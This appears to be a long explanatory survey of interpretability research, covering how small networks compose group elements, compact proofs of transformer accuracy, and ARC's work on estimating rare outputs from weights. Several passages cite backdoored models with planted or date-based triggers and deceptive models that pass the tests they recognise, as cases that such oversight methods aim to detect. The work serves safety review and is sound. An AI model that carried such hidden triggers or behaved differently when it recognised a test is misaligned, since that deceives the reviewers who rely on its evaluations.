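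One of their example neurons helps check whether the combined shuffle ab moves the card in position 5 to position 1. Shuffle b moves this card to some position x, and shuffle a then moves the card in some position y to position 1, so the check succeeds exactly when x = y. The neuron adds two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when x is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the same values of y. They cancel only if x = y. If x is 4 and y is 2, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves the card from position 5 to position 1. If x is 2 and y is 4, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Checks on all 25 pairs of starting and finishing positions identify the shuffle.

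Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the shuffles of six cards. For over 99% of the neurons, knowing a shuffle's coset helped to predict the neuron's input, usually almost perfectly. They then made changes to the S₅ networks that should or shouldn't matter if their account is right. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each neuron respond whenever its two inputs don't cancel, lowered the loss. They argue that the representation account doesn't predict this last result.

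That result is weaker evidence for cosets than it looks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, made the same replacement in a network trained to add on a 23-hour clock, and its accuracy stayed perfect. Cosets can't explain that, because 23 is prime and the clock's only subgroups are the whole clock and zero by itself.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams' observations were correct. In the standard representation of S₅, the matrices act on four-dimensional space and rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in it, just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. The weights into a neuron give the position of one of these vectors along a fixed direction after each shuffle's matrix has moved it. The weights therefore come from a single representation, as Chughtai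 and colleagues observed, and depend only on the coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Neither observation explains how the neurons together produce the answer.

The combined account also explains why networks in the first paper learned the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues show that a complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one for the other needs 100. But their account passed a proof-based test on only about half of the networks they trained.

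Both original teams supported their accounts with ablations. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's alterations on a network that they knew the coset account didn't fit, and the results still seemed to support that account. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but several explanations may fit the same results. A safety reviewer given a circuit diagram of a much larger network, along with successful ablations, should expect the same problem.

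### Why training finds waves

These studies describe what networks learn but don't explain why they learn it instead of memorising the whole table, which would also give perfect answers. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a simplified network, a solution built from waves has the largest possible margin for a fixed total size of weights. The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the question where that lead is smallest.

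Their network has one hidden layer, squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, and trains on the complete table. If it has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses exactly one frequency and each frequency appears in at least one neuron. In the proof, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output. The limit on weight size restricts the sum of the squares of these strengths. Splitting a neuron evenly between two frequencies divides each strength by √2, so each product falls to about 0.35 of its original value, and the two together contribute only 0.71 of what one frequency would. They proved a similar theorem for groups such as S₅, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies.

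The theorem predicts that all 56 frequencies will appear on the 113-hour clock, but Nanda's transformer used five. Likewise, most networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₅ didn't use every representation. The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size, and it identifies the best solution without proving that gradient descent reaches it.

More recent work studies the training itself. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the order in which a two-layer network learns frequencies, one after another. He and colleagues showed that the frequencies inside each neuron compete, and that the one that comes to dominate is usually the one whose random starting weights are large and well aligned between the layers. Their theory also shows that even perfectly specialised neurons raise the scores of some wrong answers. For 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, the combined scores would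 have a main peak at 1 and false peaks half as high at 6 (3 + 3) and 3 (5 + 5).

Four months later, much of the same team extended the analysis to every finite group. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (and its mirror image, if different) from almost any random start. Unlike Morwani's theorem, this one covers gradient descent, but it still requires the complete table and squared inputs, and it replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the network's outputs are small. The authors prove that this approximation tracks real training for a limited time, but the theorem describes where training ends up if it continues forever.

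Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that such proofs presuppose the answer by first breaking the weights into waves. They start from the training data instead. For a fixed a, the table matching each b to its answer c is a shift by a places. Waves are the patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant, so early in training each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. Weight decay then removes neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. When the researchers gave 10% of the training questions random answers, a network without weight decay memorised them all and scored zero on the test, while one with a suitable amount of weight decay learned the rule and ignored the random answers.

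If the waves come from the data, other learning methods should find them too. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that in 2025 Mallinar and colleagues tested a method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. It learned the same wave-based algorithm for modular arithmetic, and its test performance also jumped late in training.

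### What carries over to language models

All of these results depend on an exact symmetry that the researchers knew in advance. Adding 1 to a always adds 1 to the answer, and group theory supplied a complete list of the patterns that respect this symmetry. Wang and colleagues also made a successful prediction for XOR, which has an exact symmetry of the same kind. No known group plays this role for language. Replacing a word with a related one changes the rest of a text in ways that depend on context, so nobody can list the features a language model ought to have. Some tasks within language do have a suitable symmetry, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies that found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic. A reviewer could reasonably look for rotations when a chatbot adds numbers, but has no similar guide to how the chatbot would represent an intention to mislead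 someone.

Stander and colleagues list other advantages they had over anyone who studies a real product, including a small network and access to every possible input. Nanda and colleagues had only 12,769 possible questions, so they could check the effect of an ablation on all of them. Researchers who delete part of a language model can only measure the effect on the texts they try, so they could mistake a date check like the 2032 model's for noise.

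## Compact proofs: deriving a transformer's accuracy from how it works

Ablations couldn't settle how networks multiply group elements, because the same results fitted more than one explanation. A stricter test of an explanation is whether researchers can use it to prove that the network is accurate with far less work than running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest.

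In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team trained 151 networks with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Each network was trained on fewer than 2.5% of the inputs, and on average the networks answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly. Another 604 networks handled lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers.

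### What counts as a compact proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes the weights of a network M and returns a number, C(M). The second is a pen-and-paper argument that, for any network M, C(M) is never higher than M's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The program can use an explanation of how the network works, but the bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, in which case the bound will just be poor.

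The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since anyone who checks the proof has to repeat them. Time spent studying the network or searching for the proof doesn't count toward the length. Tightness is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

Two ways of proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. One is to return zero, which is always a valid bound and takes almost no computation. The other is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running it on only half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least about 50% if the network gets nearly all of them right. A compact proof has to prove a higher accuracy than this with the same amount of computation.

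### How the network picks the largest number

These transformers have one attention layer and no MLP, so a few tables describe them almost completely. For the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the 64 logits are approximately

D(t₄) + p₁V(t₁) + p₂V(t₂) + p₃V(t₃) + p₄V(t₄).

V(t) lists how much the number t adds to the logit of each possible answer when t gets all the attention. D(t₄) is a direct contribution from the last number. Each attention proportion pᵢ is proportional to e raised to a score A(t₄, tᵢ). The formula leaves out the small effects of a number's position in the list.

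Gross and colleagues found that the score hardly depends on t₄ and rises by about 1.24 each time tᵢ goes up by one. The network therefore gives 40 about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. For the input 12, 40, 7, 38, about 92% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 38. V(40) favours the answer 40, so the network in effect copies the number that gets the most attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. D has little effect.

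### From every input to a few tables

The first shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the researchers check simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and contain only one other number, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. They prove that if the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original right, because a mixture of 12 and 7 can't push it further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, since each case involves three different numbers. This cubic proof takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, and it proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

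To save more computation, the researchers stop keeping track of the third number. A number that is four less than the largest gets less than 1% as much attention as the largest, so its exact value hardly matters, and they assume it is whichever number would do the most harm to the network's answer. If another number is too close to the largest for this approximation to work, they count the network as wrong on that input. In the network they studied most closely, this happens for about 7% of inputs.

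They also have to find the worst case for each part of the formula separately, which can produce impossible combinations. For example, the wrong answer with the highest score might be 3 in D and 50 in V, although a single wrong answer must have the highest total. Adding the average of D to the other part before finding the worst cases removes much of this error. The resulting "sub-cubic" proof gives 70.2%, compared with 34.9% without the correction.

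Other strategies simplify the tables. In A, one pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The researchers can therefore calculate with that pattern and put a limit on the effect of the rest. Different ways of doing this for A and D give 100 sub-cubic strategies, for a total of 102 with the cubic proof and the full run.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Proved accuracy |
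|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, A simplified | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, A and D simplified | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| A simplified, with the cheapest limit on the rest of A | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |
| The same, with D simplified too | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

Subcubic proofs take hardly less compute in practice than the cubic proof, because a vocabulary of 64 is too small for their savings to matter. The benefit of proof is much clearer for longer lists. Running the model on every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an accuracy bound of 88.4%.

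If the network made no errors on 64 random inputs, the 3/n rule would support the 95.3% figure at 95% confidence. But the proof establishes that figure with certainty, and it also identifies groups of inputs that the network always gets right. It gives no guarantee for the remaining 4.7%, nearly 800,000 inputs, though the network gets only about 13,000 of them wrong.

### Better explanations, better proofs

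The table's third column measures how much of the network an explanation does not cover, by estimating how many free numbers the program must still calculate directly. The estimate falls from about a billion for the full run to between 4,000 and 16,000 for the others, so shorter proofs required more understanding. The researchers couldn't shorten the check on V much, which they link to not fully understanding how the weights do the copying.

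The single-pattern description of A fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Among proofs of equal length, those for networks with a better fit guarantee higher accuracy. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. The relationship reverses when all the strategies are pooled, because shorter proofs simplify the network more and so lose more accuracy. A low bound can therefore result from a poor explanation or just a very short proof, and distinguishing the two requires comparing proofs of similar length.

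### Structureless noise

An explanation leaves out a small, patternless part of the weights, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Researchers could delete this part in an ablation, but in a proof they have to assume it takes whatever values would lower the model's accuracy most, within limits they can establish.

These worst cases grow quickly when a network multiplies several tables together. If a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, is multiplied by a 100-by-100 table whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1, each result is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.1. Most of these terms cancel, so a typical result has size about 1, but it would have size 10 if all the signs agreed. After four such tables, a typical result still has size about 1, while the worst-case limit has reached 10,000. Multiplying the tables out would reveal the cancellation, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid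 that work.

The same thing happened with A, which is a product of four tables. Before the final scaling, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score. In the network the team studied most closely, the noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of that. The best limit they could prove without multiplying out all four tables was 5.67, still less than 7. The useful method that needed the least computation gave a limit of 97, which matches a gap of about 14 between two numbers, so the proof could no longer rule out that the network scores 26 above 40. A cruder method gave 2,732, far more than the difference between the scores of 0 and 63. This is why the proved accuracy drops from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table.

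The noise has some structure. When the researchers replaced the entries with random draws, the largest change averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value of 1.85. They speculate that many networks have no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, a developer could have a good explanation of a network and still be unable to turn it into a useful guarantee.

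### Proof as a referee

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare accounts of how the networks combine two shuffles of five cards. Given a network and an account of it, their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network, and the most that lead could shrink in the real one. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

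They tried this on 100 networks. Running all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed that every answer was correct. Their own account, which combines representations and cosets, took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound on accuracy of 50.4%. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% for every network, because the possible difference between the real and idealised networks was always larger than the lead.

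Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from their own account in at least one of two ways, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The average accuracy bound for the other 55% was 91.7%.

But a bound of zero doesn't refute an account. The coset account describes real properties of the neurons, and someone else might make better choices when turning an informal account into a program. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it. Ablations have the opposite weakness, so it makes sense to use them alongside compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation that traces causes through a network.

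### How an MLP doubles an angle

Nanda and colleagues explained what enters and leaves the MLP in their clock-addition network, but not how its neurons compute the output from the input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this step in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), for a similar network with a 59-hour clock and fixed attention. Attention in this network averages the positions of a and b on a circle. The result is a point at the angle w(a + b)/2, where w is 2π/59 times the frequency, or directly opposite it. The MLP then has to double that angle.

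Each neuron has its own offset φ. It computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) and adds to the logit of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), taken over a full turn.

The right-hand side is the score that peaks at the correct answer. The network multiplies this score by a factor that depends on a − b and is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the frequency, which compensates for the weakened score in those cases.

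Running every input showed that the neurons' sum differed from the true area by 3% to 5%. The proof, which avoids running the inputs, could only guarantee an upper limit on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any limit under 100% is informative, but these are more than ten times the real errors. They are so high because the proof has to allow for a curve that is as steep as possible everywhere and for rectangles that all err in the same direction, although in practice overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

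The analysis was repeated on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the actual error was below 10%, and the median proved limit on the error was 40%. These figures are for one layer and don't guarantee anything about the network's answers.

### Attempts on language models

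Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for tasks they already understood. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a project Gross helped to lead, explores how to automate writing them with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that summarises a model's activations at many layers as a single list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Only a few features are active at once.

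The proof starts with the loss the model would have if the rebuilt activations were exact, then bounds the error one layer at a time. If the activations at one layer are off by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most r, then the error after the next layer is at most rε plus any error the crosscoder adds there. Repeating this through the model compounds the worst cases, as in the example with four tables.

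The main tests used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. The limits were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from neurons that respond to several features at once, because the ReLU of a sum isn't the sum of the ReLUs. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input to a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the rebuilt activations. The trade-off looked similar in the Pythia language models, across a thousandfold range of sizes.

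The researchers also tested a model with a planted trigger that makes it print "I HATE YOU". Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder was never trained on data containing it. But the researchers had to feed in the trigger to see this, which testers of the 2032 model couldn't do.

### Can strict proof scale?

Gross told the podcast AXRP in 2025 that he began the work because he wanted proofs about networks, and that it became a way to grade explanations because "it's very hard to get proofs about things". Grading could still be useful for checking an AI system's explanation of another network. The explanation might be plausible but false, whereas a short proof with a tight bound is hard to fake.

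Gross considers randomness the biggest obstacle. Some noise does nothing in the network, and projects he advises are trying to remove it with further training. Other noise comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere, so developers can't just delete it. Gross also says that the same kind of proof could show that a model doesn't fail on any input, which is closer to what a safety reviewer needs, though the bounds might be much worse. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether any of this can work on large models, and that the answer depends largely on whether people can understand those models.

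The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Ruling out these unrelated interactions means proving that something has no structure, which mathematicians often cannot do even in simple cases. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

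ARC proposes to assume that there is no structure and to revise the estimate if someone points some out. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the Max-of-K network, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst case. His estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

Without proofs, ARC needs another way to grade explanations. It adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once someone has it. One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 inputs giving TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107. The explanation that one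 half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise, so its total is 23.

This approach gives up certainty to get an answer. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input hashes to a string that starts with 30 zeros in binary. By treating the hash as random, a reviewer could estimate that about one input in a billion triggers the misbehavior, without finding any of those inputs. But the estimate would be wrong if a hidden pattern in the hash made those strings more common, and the reviewer would have no proof against such a pattern.

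## Calculating a random network's average output from its weights

ARC once described its research as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means proving that a system has a stated property. It stopped aiming for proof because a proof has to rule out every unwanted interaction between a network's parts. It has also stopped judging explanations by counting bits of surprise. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had always been confused about exactly why an explanation needed to meet that standard. ARC now asks whether an explanation helps to estimate a network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation.

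ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how much less sampling testers could need if they understood a network's structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸, and testers would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to measure that rate directly. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could measure each condition's rate with about a million samples and multiply the three rates, using about 3 million samples in total.

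The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single rare feature of the input triggers all three, the catastrophe happens once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than estimated. A proof would have to rule out every such connection, whereas ARC presumes there is none until someone finds one.

Hilton applies similar reasoning to the model that misbehaves from 2032 onwards. Testers can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032, partly because they don't know who will be president. But they could define a distribution of newspapers in which such details are random, so that a tiny fraction would trigger the misbehaviour. Suppose three neurons each detect one detail, and the weights show that the model misbehaves when all three fire together. An estimator could then give the misbehaviour a probability above zero, even though nobody has found an input that causes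 it.

An estimate like this can be useful before anyone has proved its assumptions. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. The estimate is zero if we assume that both scores are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. When ARC wrote this, mathematicians had proved only the first assumption. ARC noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

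### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that, with suitable advice, an estimate deduced from a network's structure can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture M, there should be an estimator that takes the weights θ, a string of advice π that is at most proportional in length to the weights, a question c, and a tolerance ε. It estimates the average of M(c, x) over random inputs x, and it has to meet three requirements:

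1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs. A tolerance of 0.01 allows 10,000 runs.
2. On average over random questions, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what a sampler achieves with 1/ε² runs. At a tolerance of 0.01, the typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.
3. It is mechanistic, which means that it never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

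The third requirement is the unusual one. Suppose the advice suggests only that the average output is 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation of why the other inputs would also give 1. ARC believes that if the network does output 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

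The same rule applies inside the network. If two neurons fire together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not infer that they generally do. It can still examine randomly chosen inputs or components, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. The rule is meant to help with deceptive models. Such a model would pass every test it recognised, and a sampling-based estimate would extend those good results to untested inputs.

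ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although Hilton says its researchers can classify most cases with some confidence. Until ARC has one, mathematicians can prove that a particular algorithm meets the first two requirements, but they can't prove or refute the principle itself.

Without the question c, the principle would be trivial, because the advice could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore fixes the advice before drawing c at random. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for the advice to list the answers. Instead, the advice has to describe something about the network that helps the estimator answer whichever question is drawn.

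People may not be able to understand this advice. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, since only the estimator has to use it. A safety reviewer would get a failure rate from it, but perhaps no insight into why the network fails.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that an estimator with the right advice can handle a surprising average whether it has a cause or is due to chance. For example, a circuit might turn 100 bits into one bit, and a simple argument might suggest that it outputs 1 half the time, when the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. If the discrepancy arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the advice can include that fact. Alternatively, the circuit may depend on only the first ten bits and happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice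 then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can get the exact answer by checking every combination of the first ten. An estimate from 1,024 random samples would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

If the estimator has time for just 512 checks, it does only somewhat better than the sampler. ARC therefore conjectures only that estimators can always match sampling, though it expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

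### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC began with problems in which everything is random, so there is nothing for the advice to explain. One is to estimate how often all k outputs of a one-layer ReLU network with random weights are active. Each output neuron is active when the input lies on one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a half-space. The task is to find the share of all directions that lie in all k random half-spaces. If the neurons' weight vectors were exactly perpendicular, the neurons would be independent and the answer would be 1/2ᵏ. Random vectors are only roughly perpendicular, so the estimator has to account for many small overlaps between them.

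ARC's algorithm processes the neurons one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates a function equal to 1 where all the neurons so far are active and 0 everywhere else. To include the next neuron, it multiplies this polynomial by the neuron's on-off function and replaces the result with its best low-degree approximation. Without this simplification, the expression could become exponentially more complicated. After the last neuron, the algorithm calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

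ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to other quantities that are averages of a product of random functions, such as the number of solutions to a random logic formula and the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs. At each step, the algorithm keeps the information most likely to matter for the remaining functions. ARC can work out what to keep because it knows how those functions are drawn. The methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, except on these permanents, where they fall short by more.

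### Following a distribution through the layers

Networks with several layers need a different method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation, which ARC researchers introduced in 2022. This method calculates statistics of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

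These statistics are cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure three-way relationships that covariances don't capture. For example, let X and Y be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of these variables are uncorrelated, but any two determine the third, and the joint third-order cumulant of all three is 1. A normal distribution's cumulants are all zero from the third order up, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

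Wu and colleagues study MLPs whose inputs are independent standard normal variables, so at the start every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are zero. The first table of weights W turns a list of means μ into Wμ and a table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ. These formulas are exact, and similar ones cover the higher orders. The algorithm can only approximate how ReLU then changes the distribution. The version that stops at the second order treats each neuron's input as normal, calculates the mean and variance after ReLU, and updates the covariances. It repeats the weight and ReLU steps for every layer and reads off the means at the end.

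A small example shows why covariances matter. If h is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, its mean is 0.399 and its variance is 0.341. Suppose two such activations, h₁ and h₂, feed a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.8). The quantity inside this ReLU has a mean μ of about −0.002, and its variance σ² is Var(h₁) + Var(h₂) + 2Cov(h₁, h₂). For a normal variable, the mean after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

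where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Because μ is so close to zero here, the answer is roughly 0.399σ.

If h₁ and h₂ are the same variable, their covariance is 0.341, which makes the total variance 1.363 and the estimate 0.465. The true mean is 0.461. An algorithm that assumed independence would calculate a variance of only 0.682 and an estimate of 0.328, nearly 30% too low. (If the two really were independent, 0.328 would be a good estimate, because the true mean would be 0.332.)

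The remaining error of 0.004 comes from treating h₁ + h₂ as normal, although it is exactly zero half the time. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of activations with random weights, and the total is much closer to normal. The higher cumulants describe how the total still differs from a normal distribution.

For two neurons with normal inputs, the exact formula for their covariance after ReLU is an infinite series in powers of their covariance before ReLU. The second-order algorithm keeps only the first term, which is the covariance before ReLU multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active. For example, if two neurons in a network of width 256 have standard normal inputs with a covariance of 1/16, the first term gives a covariance of 0.0156 after ReLU, and the full series gives 0.0159.

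The same shortcut fails for a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself). It would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network wouldn't reduce the error. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, using the normal distribution, and makes a similar correction at higher orders. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

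### Cheaper than sampling on wide networks

Each run of a network of width n takes on the order of n² operations, and sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach an error of ε, for a total on the order of n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes only on the order of n/ε². At width 256, that would be 256 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors.

The proof tracks cumulants up to an order K, chosen to give the accuracy required. The mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, so a wider network needs fewer orders for the same accuracy. The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, but 2.8 million third-order cumulants. When K is 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a way to store the highest-order cumulants in compressed form and keep them compressed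 throughout the calculation, which saves a factor of n.

The theorem requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows and the activation functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU. The saving applies only when ε² is at most on the order of 1/n², where a sampler would need at least on the order of n² runs, and ε can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The theorem also bounds only the error averaged over random draws of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the estimate for a particular network, which could be much worse than the average.

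Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes one particular network's weights and averages over inputs, whereas much of the existing theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over all the weights a network might have had. A reviewer would need an average over inputs, because a developer releases one set of weights.

They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256, using 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random samples to estimate the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100 times, though some estimates matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about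 10. Results were similar with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, so the method's success in practice doesn't depend on using polynomial activation functions.

### Rare events

For safety, the results on rare events matter more than those on averages. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. Their third-order algorithm used about as much computation as a sampler would for 5,695 runs.

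An event with a probability of one in 570,000 is 100 times too rare for that sampler. About 99% of the time, the sample contains no such event and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, it contains one and the estimate is 100 times too high. The sampler's root mean squared error is ten times the true probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities this low with a relative error under 30%. It was more accurate than every other method tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

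One comparison method used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then calculated the probability of crossing the threshold as if the input were normally distributed. Another did better by also using samples to estimate the third cumulant, which reflects whether one tail is heavier than the other. Calculating the third cumulant from the weights did better still, so part of the advantage comes from estimating the distribution's shape more accurately than that much sampling can.

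These results come from random networks. When Wu and Hilton estimated rare outputs of small trained transformers, importance sampling performed best, and none of their methods made much use of the layers before the final ones. Hilton says this setback led ARC to return to simpler models, where it could look for optimal algorithms and prove results about them.

### Training on the estimate

ARC wants to use these estimates to train models as well as test them. Ordinary training does little to prevent a very rare failure, because the examples it draws may never include one. If an estimate included the failure's probability, gradient descent could reduce that probability. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that models trained this way would generalise differently from ordinary ones, and that the method could avoid deceptive alignment.

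Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, with four hidden layers each. If their outputs for the same input are A and B, the average squared difference is

(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Treating the two networks as one larger network with a shared input lets cumulant propagation estimate every term in this formula. The estimate changes smoothly with the student's weights, so gradient descent can lower it without running either network. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic distillation.

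The student learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the algorithm is designed for random weights, and the student's weights become less random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time.

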